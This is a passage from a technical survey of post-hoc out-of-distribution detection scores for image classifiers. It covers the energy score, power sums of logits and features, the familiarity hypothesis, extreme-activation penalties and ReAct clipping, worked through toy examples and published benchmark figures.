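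The energy score reaches the upper bound when all the logits are equal, which means the network gives every class the same probability. In a network with 1,000 classes, an input with every logit at 5 gets an energy score of 11.91 and an MSP of 0.001. An input with one logit at 11 and the rest at 0 gets an energy score of 11.02 and an MSP of 0.98. The energy score therefore ranks the first input as more likely to belong to a known class, which is hard to justify.

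Real logits are less extreme, but the bonus still seems to hurt on large problems. *GEN* (2023) compares the scores on six ImageNet classifiers and four collections of unknown images. The energy score had a lower average AUROC than MaxLogit for five of the six classifiers, and the largest drop was from 75.5% to 71.3%. Only ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, improved, from 94.6% to 94.9%. Summing only the largest logits helped most of the networks, but not ViT-B/16. *GEN* attributes this to noise in the smallest logits, which matters more when there are hundreds of them.

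### Temperature

Liu and colleagues' definition also includes a temperature $T$, which divides the logits before the exponentials and multiplies the logarithm afterwards:

$$s_T = T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

The upper bound becomes $m + T\log K$. As $T$ approaches 0 the gap closes and the score becomes MaxLogit. For large $T$, expanding the exponentials gives approximately

$$s_T \approx T\log K + \bar z + \frac{v}{2T}$$

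where $\bar z$ is the mean of the input's logits and $v$ is their variance. The first term is the same for every input and the last one shrinks as $T$ grows, so the ranking comes to depend on the mean logit. For A, B and C the mean is 0 in each case. At $T = 10$ their scores are 15.28, 14.11 and 15.06, a spread of 1.17, compared with 4.85 at $T = 1$. Even small differences in mean logit could then change their order.

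Liu and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and found that higher ones made known and unknown inputs harder to separate. They recommend $T = 1$, which leaves the score with no parameters to tune. *GEN* gives an example of how sharp the decline can be: average AUROC was 88.7% at $T = 0.5$, 87.8% at $T = 1$ and 62.3% at $T = 2$. (The caption describes these as averages over six networks, but the values at $T = 1$ match those of a single one, a Swin transformer.)

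This matters even for someone who never sets a temperature, because a common way to calibrate a classifier is to divide all its logits by a constant. If the constant is 2, the ordinary energy score of the calibrated network ranks inputs exactly as $s_2$ does on the original network. Dividing the logits this way doesn't change MaxLogit rankings.

### A shift that the training loss cannot detect

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the softmax output for the correct class $y$. In terms of the energy score, it is

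$$L = -\log p_y = s - z_y$$

Adding a constant to every logit raises $s$ and $z_y$ by the same amount, so the loss stays the same. Adding 2 to each of B's logits gives (5, 3, 1, −1). The top softmax output is still 0.865 and the loss for the first class is still 0.145, but the energy score rises from 3.15 to 5.15. With a threshold of 4, the system rejects B with its original logits but accepts it with the shifted logits.

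The constant can be different for every input. Two networks could therefore agree on every label, softmax output and loss value, and still rank inputs in completely different orders by energy score. Minimizing the loss during training would not favor either network.

### Why the level is often stable in practice

Trained networks seldom show large shifts of this kind, and the gradients of the loss explain why. The logit of class $k$ is $z_k = w_k \cdot \varphi + b_k$, where $w_k$ is the class's weight row, $\varphi$ is the feature vector and $b_k$ is a constant called the bias. The gradient of the loss with respect to that logit is

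$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k$$

where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The $p_k$ add up to 1 and so do the $t_k$, so the gradients over all the logits add up to 0. If the toy image belongs to the first class, they are −0.135, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.002.

The gradient for a weight row is the logit's gradient multiplied by the features. With features (2, 1), the four row gradients are (−0.270, −0.135), (0.234, 0.117), (0.032, 0.016) and (0.004, 0.002), which add up to (0, 0). Gradient descent subtracts the same multiple of each gradient from its row, so the sum of the rows doesn't change. The toy layer's rows add up to (−1, 2) before the step and after it. The same argument applies to the biases, and to averages over batches of images. After any number of steps,

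$$\sum_k z_k = \Big(\sum_k w_k\Big)\cdot\varphi + \sum_k b_k$$

where both sums over the parameters still have the values they had before training.

If the layer's weights and biases all start at zero, the logits of every input always add up to zero. If the weights start as independent random numbers around zero, they largely cancel when averaged over the classes. With 1,000 classes, an entry of the average row of weights is typically about 3% as large as an entry of a single starting row. The mean logit is then a small, random combination of the features, and there is no particular reason for it to be higher for known inputs.

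Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive the constant sum from the fact that softmax ignores a common shift. Their proof covers gradient descent with infinitely small steps, but the sum also survives steps of ordinary size, because the changes cancel exactly at each one. Several conditions have to hold:

- **Loss.** The loss must be cross-entropy on softmax outputs, with targets that add up to 1. An extra term that acts on the logits directly can move the sum.
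- **Optimiser.** Plain gradient descent keeps the sum constant, and so does momentum that starts from zero. Adam, a popular alternative, rescales the step for each weight separately, so the changes no longer cancel.
- **Weight decay.** This common technique shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which makes the sum decay towards zero. At a constant learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, it falls to about 37% of its starting value after 100,000 steps.
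- **Precision.** The arithmetic must be accurate enough for the gradients to cancel.

*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that once the correct logit exceeds the others by about 16, single-precision arithmetic rounds its gradient to exactly zero. The wrong classes still have tiny gradients, so the gradients no longer sum to zero and the average weight row starts to drift opposite to the average feature vector. This drift pushes the features the other way, and both grow exponentially. In these experiments even the correct-class logits became strongly negative. Computing just the logits and loss in double precision removed the resulting jumps in the loss.

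The drift appeared in long training runs without weight decay, so it is probably rare in the image classifiers researchers use to test these scores. But it would hurt the energy score, because the common shift would be most negative for inputs with long feature vectors, and known inputs tend to have the longest ones.

Measurements on ordinary networks fit the derivation fairly well. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) examined the last layers of five networks with between two and 1,000 classes. The biases were small, the weight rows had similar lengths, and the cosines of the angles between rows were close to −1/(K − 1). Rows of equal length with exactly those cosines add up to zero. The match was looser with many classes, because rows for related classes, such as dog breeds, point in slightly similar directions. If 1,000 rows of equal length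 had an average cosine of 0.01 between them, their mean would be about a tenth as long as a single row.

In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) calculated the direction in feature space that raises all the logits equally. In many of their networks, it lined up almost perfectly with the direction to which the last layer responds least, excluding directions the layer ignores completely. Features would have to move a long way in that direction to change the logits noticeably.

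A plain sum of the logits is therefore a poor guide to whether an input is known. The logits of A, B and C all add up to 0, although A is a clear example of a known class and B is not. A useful sum needs a nonlinear function of each logit, such as the exponential, which gives large positive logits more weight than negative ones of the same size. Cubing is also nonlinear, but the cubes of opposite logits cancel, so the cubes of B's logits still add up to 0.

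The constant sum also changes what the energy score can be said to measure. Each logit equals $\log p_k + s$, so if the logits average zero,

$$s = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k$$

For B, the logarithms of the four softmax outputs are −0.145, −2.145, −4.145 and −6.145, and the negative of their average is 3.145. In such a network, the energy score can be computed from the full list of softmax outputs. Its advantage over MSP is that it also uses the small outputs, and it rises as the outputs for the wrong classes get closer to zero.

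### The experiments of 2020

Liu and colleagues tested the score on WideResNet, a common image network, with CIFAR-10 or the similar 100-class CIFAR-100 as the known classes. The unknown inputs came from six image collections, including textures, house numbers and several sets of scenes. The averages were:

| Known classes | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
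| CIFAR-10 | 51.0% | 33.0% | 90.9% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.4% | 73.6% | 75.5% | 79.6% |

When house numbers were the known classes, the average FPR95 fell by 8.7 points. The 18-point drop on CIFAR-10 attracted the most attention, but AUROC there rose by only one point. On textures and house numbers, AUROC fell even though FPR95 improved.

Ambiguous known images may explain the difference, because low-scoring known inputs affect FPR95 much more than AUROC. MSP gives low scores to known images that, like C, resemble two classes. The energy score ranks these images higher, which allows a higher threshold that rejects more unknown inputs.

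In later results on CIFAR-10, however, the energy score had a higher FPR95 than MSP. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Yang, 2026) lists figures from OpenOOD, a shared benchmark for OOD detectors. When the unknown images came from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, FPR95 was 61.3% for the energy score and 48.2% for MSP. On less similar images, such as digits and textures, it was 41.7% for the energy score and 31.7% for MSP. AUROC differed by no more than half a point in either comparison. The energy score's FPR95 also varied by about five points between training runs. The large gain reported in 2020 therefore seems specific to one network and one set of tests.

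Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to produce useful energy scores. They used known images together with a large collection of other web images, which served as known unknowns. An added loss term penalised known images whose energy scores were too low and outside images whose scores were too high. The average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for Outlier Exposure, an earlier method that trains the softmax outputs to be uniform on the outside images. The extra term makes the loss depend on the common level of the logits, so the shift argument no longer applies. However, the method needs retraining and outside data, so it isn't a post-hoc score.

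### The dispute over density

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer the energy score, which is that it follows the probability density of the inputs. A density $p(x)$ is high where training images are common and low where they are rare, so its logarithm would seem an ideal score. The idea builds on *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), which observes that the logits of any classifier can define a density:

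$$p(x) = \frac{e^{s(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. If the formula holds, $s$ equals the log-density plus a constant. Adding the same number to all of an input's logits changes this density but not the class probabilities. The 2019 work uses this freedom to train the network to fit the density of the images as well as their labels.

Liu and colleagues interpret ordinarily trained networks in the same way. They argue that minimizing the loss raises the correct logit of each training image, and that this also raises the energy score, which stays close to the largest logit. This is often true. For example, a small gradient step on B's logits, with the first class correct, raises the energy score. However, a rise on the training images does not make the score a density, because it does not constrain the score on other inputs.

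In any trained network, we can subtract each input's energy score from its logits. B's logits then become (−0.145, −2.145, −4.145, −6.145). Every label, softmax output and loss value stays the same, but the energy score is now 0 for every input, so the formula assigns the same density to photographs and to static. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two versions, so neither can have learned the density of the images from it.

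The energy score can also rise without limit as an input moves away from the training data, whereas a log-density should fall. Doubling the toy image's features raises its score from 3.15 to 6.02, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 30.00. The Euclidean version of OpenMax rejected that last input.

In *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, Burapacheep and Li (2024) qualify the 2020 paper, which Yixuan Li also co-wrote, by stating that the energy score of unconstrained logits does not necessarily reflect the log-density. They instead train the network so that every feature vector has length 1 and each class has a mean direction $\mu_c$. They model the density of features in class $c$ as proportional to $e^{\kappa\,\mu_c\cdot\varphi}$, where $\kappa$ sets how tightly the class clusters around its mean. If the classes are equally common, summing these densities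 gives the softmax denominator, apart from a constant factor. The energy score then equals the log-density plus a constant, up to scale.

The proof is sound, but it applies to the density of features, not images, and it assumes that real features follow the model. With ImageNet as the known classes, average FPR95 on dissimilar images was 15.3%, compared with 38.4% for the energy score on an ordinary network. The two networks were trained differently, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the density interpretation.

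Fine-tuning with outside images doesn't make the original claim true either. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning is equivalent to training a discriminator between the known images and the outside ones. What the energy score measures after fine-tuning depends on which outside images the researchers chose.

*Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) calls the energy score provably aligned with the density of the inputs, and Xu and Yang use nearly the same words in 2026. This cannot be proved for a network with ordinary training. Even a correct density might not be enough to detect unknown classes, since Liu and colleagues note that generative models, which estimate densities directly, can assign high values to unknown images. The case for the energy score therefore rests on its experimental results. Converting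 the score into the probability that an input is unknown would require further assumptions.

### A common final step

The energy score is now used more often as the last step of another method than on its own. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) uses it by default after clipping the features, partly because it needs no tuning. Later activation-shaping methods such as ASH and SCALE also use it.

Zöngür and colleagues (2025) do the same after removing the feature directions that barely affect the logits. They then combine the energy score with a second score, which compares the removed part of the features with that of training images. Xu and Yang instead train the classifier with a limit on how much any single weight can contribute to a logit, then apply the standard energy score. On CIFAR-10, their training raised the energy score's AUROC from 87.6% to 91.6% when the unknown images resembled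 the known ones. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, the gain on similar images was negligible.

*TriScore* (October 2026) subtracts each class's average logit, measured on a calibration set, before computing the energy score. Some classes tend to get larger logits than others on known images, even when the evidence in a particular image is no stronger. The subtraction removes this fixed offset for each class, but it cannot undo a shift that varies from input to input, such as the one between B and B plus 2.

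Guarrera and colleagues had addressed the same unevenness by setting a separate threshold for each predicted class, so that each class has about the same rate of false rejections. With a single threshold, a system that rejects 5% of known images overall can reject far more than 5% in some classes and far less in others, and its overall rate changes whenever the mix of known classes changes.

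## Summing cubes and other powers of activations

The exponential is only one of the functions that give large activations extra weight. A power sum raises each activation to a fixed power $n$ instead:

$$P_n = a_1^n + a_2^n + \dots + a_N^n$$

The $a_i$ can be the logits or the features, and $P_3$ is the sum of their cubes. Like the energy score, a power sum needs no training images. Cubing keeps a number's sign. Logits are often negative, but the features of most image networks never are, so $P_3$ measures different things in the two layers.

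### Cubes of the logits

| Vector | Logits | Sum of squares | Sum of cubes | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 1, −4, −5) | 106 | 324 | 8.00 |
| B | (3, 1, −1, −3) | 20 | 0 | 3.15 |
| C | (5, 5, −5, −5) | 100 | 0 | 5.69 |

In many trained networks, the logits of each input average roughly zero, so the sum of cubes measures their asymmetry. It is positive when one class stands out and the others lie slightly below zero, as in (3, −1, −1, −1), which gives 24. It is negative when the logits rule out one class but don't separate the rest, as in (1, 1, 1, −3), which gives −24. The logits of B and C are symmetric about zero, so their cubes cancel. With only two known classes, logits that average zero are always $a$ and $-a$, so the sum of cubes is 0 for every input.

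The zero for B is a serious defect. The network assigns B to the first class with a softmax output of 0.865, yet B gets the same sum as four logits of 0, which carry no evidence for any class. The zero for C depends on the number of classes, because its two leading classes are half of the four. With 1,000 classes, if two logits are 10 and the other 998 are slightly negative, the cubes add up to about 2,000, twice the total when only one logit is 10.

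Having many classes also adds noise to the sum. Suppose one of 1,000 logits is 10 and the other 999 are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The large logit contributes 1,000 to the sum of cubes, while the other logits' total has a standard deviation of about 980 across inputs. With exponentials, the large logit contributes 22,026 and the others' total has a standard deviation of about 1,710. Real logits aren't independent, but the comparison suggests that cubing doesn't amplify a large logit enough to pick out one class among a thousand.

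The power series of the exponential shows how the two scores are related:

$$\sum_k e^{z_k} = K + P_1 + \frac{P_2}{2} + \frac{P_3}{6} + \frac{P_4}{24} + \dots$$

$P_1$ is 0 when the logits average zero. For B, the odd terms vanish and the even terms, 4 + 10 + 6.83 + 2.03 + ..., sum to 23.22. The quadratic term is never negative, so it reflects B's spread even though the cubes cancel. For A, the quadratic term is 53 and the cubic term is 54, but higher powers make up more than 95% of the full sum of 2,983.70. The sum of cubes is therefore a poor approximation to the energy score.

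The low powers matter more when the logits are small. At a temperature of 10, A's quadratic term falls to 0.53 and its cubic term to 0.054, so asymmetry barely affects the score.

Like the energy score, the sum of cubes changes when the same constant is added to every logit. Adding 2 to each of B's logits raises the sum from 0 to 152. Subtracting the mean logit before cubing prevents this, but B then scores 0 whatever constant is added to its logits.

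### Powers of the features

Most image networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative activations with zero, before they compute the features. None of the features is then negative, so they can't cancel, and raising any one of them raises the power sum. For example, one input might have a single feature at 6 and five at 0, while another has all six at 1. The features sum to 6 for both inputs, but their cubes sum to 216 for the first and 6 for the second.

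| Sum over the six features | One 6, five 0s | Six 1s |
|---|---|---|
| Square roots | 2.4 | 6 |
| Features themselves | 6 | 6 |
| Squares | 36 | 6 |
| Cubes | 216 | 6 |
| Exponentials | 408.4 | 16.3 |

For a fixed total, powers above 1 favour activation concentrated in a few features, and powers below 1 favour activation spread over many. (Each zero adds 1 to the sum of exponentials.)

Taking a root doesn't change how a score ranks inputs. The sum of squares therefore ranks them exactly as its square root does, and that root is the feature magnitude, or Euclidean length of the feature vector. More generally, $(\sum_i |a_i|^p)^{1/p}$ is the $p$-norm. It equals the sum of non-negative features at $p = 1$ and the magnitude at $p = 2$, and it approaches the largest feature as $p$ grows. The sum of cubes corresponds to $p = 3$.

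It is hard to find a published test of the plain sum of cubes or exponentials of the features, used alone as a rejection score. Several experiments test similar scores, starting with the plain sum of the features themselves.

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, introduced a score called GradNorm. It measures how far the softmax outputs are from uniform, takes the gradient of that measure with respect to every weight in the last layer, and adds up the absolute values. The gradient for the weight that connects feature $i$ to class $k$ is $\varphi_i(p_k - 1/K)$, so the total splits into two factors:

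$$\text{GradNorm} = \Big(\sum_i |\varphi_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_k \big|p_k - \tfrac{1}{K}\big|\Big)$$

The first factor is the plain sum of the features and the second depends only on the softmax outputs. For the toy image the score is 3 × 1.23, or 3.69. Huang and colleagues tested each factor separately on a ResNetv2-101, an image network trained on ImageNet, with four collections of unknown images:

| Score | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
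|---|---|---|
| Sum of features | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| Output factor | 73.2% | 81.7% |
| GradNorm (product) | 54.7% | 86.3% |
| MSP | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Energy score | 71.0% | 82.7% |

The sum of features had a lower AUROC than MSP, but the product of that sum and the output factor beat every other score in the table. The features therefore contain useful information that the softmax outputs lack.

In the same experiments, Huang and colleagues also replaced the sum of absolute gradients with $p$-norms, including $p$ = 0.3, 2, 3 and 4, and with the single largest gradient. The plain sum did best on all four collections, and the largest gradient did worst. They suggest that higher powers give too much weight to a few large elements. The results are only weak evidence against cubing features, because the power applies to the output factor as well as the features. At $p = 3$ the output factor depends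 mostly on the largest softmax output, which could explain the decline even if cubing the features did no harm.

### Feature magnitude during training

Vaze and colleagues tested the sum of squares more directly. They trained a small network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tracked the average feature magnitude of test images. The magnitudes were similar for known and unknown classes at first, but grew much more for known classes during training.

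One reason is that the training loss favors long feature vectors for images that the network classifies correctly and shorter ones for images that it gets wrong. In the toy example, doubling the features lowers the loss from 0.145 to 0.018 if the image belongs to the first class, but raises it from 2.145 to 4.018 if the image belongs to the second. Vaze and colleagues argue that unknown images resemble the uncertain training images and so also end up with short vectors. This is plausible, but the loss places no constraint on unknown images, so only experiments can establish it.

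In the experiments, feature magnitude performed remarkably well as a score by itself. Vaze and colleagues chose MaxLogit for their main comparisons, because it keeps the magnitude and adds information about direction. Without a bias, the logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert \varphi \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the features and the class's weight row. A long vector that points away from every row has a large magnitude but a low MaxLogit.

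On the same well-trained networks, MaxLogit had a higher AUROC than MSP on all six standard open-set tests. The gain was largest on CIFAR-10, where AUROC rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, and smallest on Tiny ImageNet, where it rose from 82.7% to 83.0%. Longer training, stronger data augmentation and other training changes made a much larger difference, having already raised MSP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from a published 67.7% to 90.1%.

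Magnitude was less useful when accepted images also had to be labeled correctly. In an early run on Tiny ImageNet, switching from MSP to MaxLogit raised AUROC from 68.9% to 69.6% but lowered AUOSCR from 51.4% to 50.7%. A known image that the network mislabels can still have a long feature vector.

### Peaks before pooling

In a convolutional network, each feature is usually the average of a grid of activations called a channel. Each channel responds to some pattern, and each cell of the grid covers one part of the image. Averaging the grid, known as global average pooling, discards information about peaks. For example, a channel with six cells gives a feature of 1 whether one cell is 6 and the rest are 0 or all six are 1. No function of the features can distinguish these cases, but a power sum over the cells could.

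Wan, Zhang and colleagues use this lost information in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (2024). For each channel, they divide the largest activation by the mean and square the result, then average over the channels. The channel with one 6 scores 36 and the channel with six 1s scores 1. They reason that a channel learns to detect a pattern in the training images, so a known image that contains the pattern produces a high peak where the pattern occurs, while an unknown image is more likely to produce weak responses across the grid.

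They checked this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with textures as the unknown images. In most channels, known images had clearly higher peaks than unknown images with the same mean activation. Combining the new score with existing ones reduced FPR95 from 15.1% to 7.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.7% to 29.9% on ImageNet.

These results support the idea that concentrated activation is a sign of a known class, but only for concentration within a channel. They provide little evidence about whether known images concentrate their activation in a few features, which would raise a sum of cubes over the features. The ratio also doesn't depend on overall strength, since multiplying every activation by 10 leaves it unchanged.

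Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, measure strength before pooling. Their score, FeatureNorm, sets negative values to zero, takes the Euclidean length of each channel's grid, and averages the lengths over the channels. The peaked channel has length 6 and the flat one 2.4, so the score increases with both strength and concentration.

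The choice of layer matters. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, unknown images activated the last block of layers so strongly that they were hard to separate from known ones, but activated the block before it only weakly. To choose a block without outside data, Yu and colleagues cut training images into nine tiles and shuffled the tiles. They picked the block in which the original images had the largest FeatureNorm relative to the shuffled versions. This was the second-to-last block in ResNet18 and the last one in VGG16.

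On CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet, average FPR95 fell from 28.7% with the energy score to 13.5% with FeatureNorm. On ResNet18 it fell only from 29.7% to 25.7%, and results varied widely between collections. FPR95 on house numbers fell from 30.5% to 7.1%, but on scenes from the Places365 collection it rose from 43.7% to 62.5%. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to low-level complexity. House numbers are visually simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs and activate the network less from the early layers on, while the scenes are about as complex as the photographs. If so, FeatureNorm partly detects visual simplicity, which helps little with unknown classes photographed in the same style as the known ones.

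With ImageNet as the known data, FeatureNorm beat the other post-hoc scores on VGG16 and MobileNetV3 but did worse than them on ResNet50. Yu and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, narrowed the gap between known and unknown images in ResNet50.

### The familiarity hypothesis

All these scores except the peak ratio assume that strong activation indicates a known class. To explain why this might be true, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that MaxLogit and similar scores work mainly by detecting that familiar features are missing, rather than by detecting anything new in the image. A network trained on cats and dogs has features for whiskers and snouts but had no reason to develop one for bicycle handlebars. A picture of a bicycle therefore activates few of its features, and all the logits stay low.

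The first evidence comes from a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Images of those classes activated about ten features above a level of 1, while images of the other four classes activated about six. The gap persisted at all but the lowest thresholds.

Fewer active features could reflect different backgrounds, so they isolated the effect of the object. They used photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset that marks the outline of each object, with eight known classes and seven unknown ones. In the images of known classes, they blurred the object but not the background and recorded how each feature changed. A feature that falls when the object is blurred responds to the presence of something in the object, while one that rises responds to an absence.

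They then looked at unknown images. For each one they compared every feature's contribution to the largest logit (the feature times its weight) with its average contribution for known images of that class. The unknown image with the lowest MaxLogit fell short of the average as follows:

| Effect of blurring on the feature | Weight for the class | Shortfall in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Feature falls | positive | 6.23 |
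| Feature rises | negative | 1.11 |
| Feature rises | positive | 0.05 |
| Feature falls | negative | 0.13 |

The first row accounts for 83% of the total. Across all 857 unknown images, features of this type explained almost all the variation in MaxLogit. This is good evidence that the missing activation comes from the object.

The features in the second row are a problem for scores that sum over features. They become more active when the familiar object is missing, and their negative weights then lower the logit. A plain sum, a sum of cubes and the feature magnitude all ignore the weights, so they count the extra activation as evidence for a known class.

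Dietterich and Guyer also derived three predictions and tested them:

- **MaxLogit should beat the Mahalanobis score.** That score measures the distance from the features to the nearest class mean, adjusted for how the features vary together. It treats features as relevant even when the predicted class does not use them. Over five tests, AUROC ranged from 73.2% to 88.3% for MaxLogit and from 45.4% to 63.5% for the Mahalanobis score.
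- **Hiding a known object should make it look unknown.** Blurring the objects in the known images reduced AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%.
- **Extra classes should help.** Adding 80 other CIFAR-100 classes to the ten known ones during training raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, even though the score used only the logits of the original ten.

All three predictions came true, but they would also follow from other explanations. Blurring the object should hurt almost any score that depends on it, and extra classes give a network more data to learn from. The Mahalanobis score may also fail because of magnitude. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) artificially shrank the feature vectors of unknown images, and when the vectors were about half their original length, the Mahalanobis score accepted every image. A score of this kind can therefore treat weak activation as a sign of a known class, whereas a score based on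 feature magnitude treats it as a sign of an unknown one.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that unknown inputs cluster around one point in a trained network's feature space. They score each input by its distance from that point. Feature magnitude is the special case where the point is the origin.

The hypothesis also implies some failures. For example, an image that contains both a dog and an unfamiliar object activates all the dog features, so a network trained to recognize dogs accepts it. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately.

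### Unknown inputs with very large activations

Inputs from unknown classes can also produce strong activations. ReAct clips large features before scoring because unknown images can produce unusually large activations. PostMax divides the largest logit by the feature magnitude, which can help only if unknown inputs have long feature vectors relative to their logits. *Mahalanobis++* concludes that the basic assumptions of feature-norm detectors can fail, and that such detectors may need special training.

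Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, prove that one kind of unknown input must produce large features. Suppose that multiplying one or more of an input's variables by an ever larger factor makes the softmax output for some class approach 1. The logit for that class must then exceed the others by an ever larger amount. Since the weights of the last layer are fixed, at least one feature must grow without limit. The theorem doesn't prove the converse, so a large feature alone does not show that an input is unknown.

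They turn this into a penalty on any existing score $S$:

$$S' = S - \lambda \sqrt{\sum_i \max(\varphi_i - \tau,\, 0)^2}$$

The cut-off $\tau$ is 1.1 times a very high percentile of the features on known validation data, so known inputs rarely incur a penalty. The multiplier $\lambda$ puts the penalty on a scale similar to the score's. With invented values of $\tau = 5$ and $\lambda = 3$, the toy image keeps its energy score of 3.15. Multiplying its features by ten, to (20, 10), raises the energy score to 30.00, but the penalty for exceeding $\tau$ by 15 and 5 lowers it to −17.4.

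The penalty helped most on tables of patient data. One test used a network trained on records from eICU, an intensive-care database, with unknown inputs made by multiplying one variable by 10, 100 or 1,000. The AUROCs were:

| Multiplier | MSP | MSP with penalty | Energy score | Energy score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.9% | 69.5% | 46.4% | 69.2% |
| 100 | 30.6% | 87.3% | 28.6% | 87.1% |
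| 1,000 | 13.2% | 93.6% | 13.2% | 93.6% |

Without the penalty, more extreme inputs looked more like known ones. The penalty also helped several scores when the unknown inputs were real records from a different hospital database. It made little difference with a Transformer, a network design that suffered less from overconfidence.

The penalty also made little difference on ordinary photographs. For a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on other image collections, it raised MSP's AUROC from 88.4% to 88.7% and left the energy score's AUROC at 90.4%. One likely reason is that a pixel has a maximum value, while a laboratory result entered in the wrong unit can be a thousand times too large. Someone who deliberately alters an input can also push any of these scores up or down.

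The two views of strong activation are compatible, because an unknown image can activate fewer features than a known one and still activate one of them far too strongly. For example, a known image might activate ten features at 2 each, while an unknown image activates one of the ten at 6, five at 1 and four at 0.

| Score | Known image | Unknown image |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of features | 20 | 11 |
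| Feature magnitude | 6.32 | 6.40 |
| Sum of cubes | 80 | 221 |
| Sum of exponentials | 73.9 | 421.0 |

The plain sum correctly ranks the known image above the unknown one. The two magnitudes are nearly equal, and the sums of cubes and of exponentials are far higher for the unknown image. A single very large feature is enough to reverse the ranking. Clipping every feature at 2 before cubing would reduce the unknown image's sum of cubes to 13 without changing the known image's.

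High powers should therefore help if the strong activations come from familiar patterns, and hurt if those activations are stray responses to unfamiliar ones. The GradNorm experiments of Huang and colleagues support using low powers, but nobody seems to have varied the power of the features alone on the same networks.

### Dividing by a norm instead

A power sum can also serve as a divisor, which removes the effect of magnitude. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, subtract the mean logit $\bar z$ from each logit, divide by the $p$-norm of the result, and take the largest value:

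$$S = \max_k \frac{z_k - \bar z}{\left(\sum_j |z_j - \bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

At $p = 3$, A scores 8/8.89 = 0.90, B scores 3/3.83 = 0.78 and C scores 5/7.94 = 0.63, which is the same order as with MSP. (The norm uses absolute values, so A's cubes add up to 702 here instead of 324.) Doubling an input's logits or adding a constant to all of them leaves the score unchanged. Because of the centring, the score can also be computed from softmax outputs alone.

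The power controls how much the small logits count. At $p = 1$, hundreds of slightly positive and negative logits can add up to a large divisor. With a larger $p$, the divisor depends mostly on the few logits that are largest in absolute value. Cattelan and Silva argue that this corrects underconfidence in networks that give too much probability to unlikely classes, possibly because their training used softened labels. If $p$ is too large, the divisor is close to the largest absolute value, and the score is close to 1 for every input whose top logit also has the largest absolute value.

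They chose $p$ on 5,000 held-out images and tested the score on 84 ImageNet classifiers. The task was to reject misclassified images of known classes, so the results don't directly measure how well the score detects unknown classes. The measure runs from 0 for a perfect ordering of correct and incorrect predictions to 1 for a random one:

| Classifier | MSP | MaxLogit | MaxLogit divided by the norm |
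|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 0.440 | 0.768 | 0.169 |
| VGG16 | 0.184 | 0.338 | 0.202 |

EfficientNet-V2-XL was chosen as an extreme case because MSP performs poorly on it, while VGG16 is an example of a network on which MSP already works well. Dividing by the norm improved considerably on MSP for 58 of the 84 classifiers. Plain MaxLogit did not improve on MSP by more than 0.01 for any of them.

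MaxLogit failed here but succeeded in the experiments by Vaze and colleagues, where the task was to detect unknown classes. Magnitude seems to be a better indicator of whether the network has seen this kind of object before than of whether it chose the right label. An operator who wants to reject both unknown classes and misclassified known images may therefore have to accept worse detection of one to improve detection of the other.

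## Clipping, pruning and rescaling activations before scoring

The scores described so far use the network's features unchanged. Activation shaping edits the features to widen the gap between the scores of known and unknown images. It then passes the edited features through the last linear layer and computes a score, usually the energy score, from the new logits.

To compare the edits, take an image with features (6, 2, 1, 1, 0) and a network with two known classes, whose weight rows are (1, −0.5, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1, 1). The logits are 5 and 4, so the network picks the first class. The energy score is 5.31.

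### ReAct: a ceiling on every feature

ReAct replaces every feature above a cut-off $c$ with $c$ itself:

$$\varphi_i' = \min(\varphi_i,\, c)$$

The cut-off is a percentile of the features that known images produce, usually the 90th. With $c = 3$, the example becomes (3, 2, 1, 1, 0). The logits are now 2 and 4, and the energy score is 4.13. Clipping also changes the predicted class, because the first class depended on the one large feature.

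Sun and colleagues chose clipping after plotting the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For known images, the features had roughly the same average. For unknown images, the averages varied far more from feature to feature, and some were very high. They modelled the features as normal distributions with negative values set to zero. In that model, clipping lowers the average feature value more for unknown images than for known ones if the unknown images' features are more variable and more skewed towards high values.

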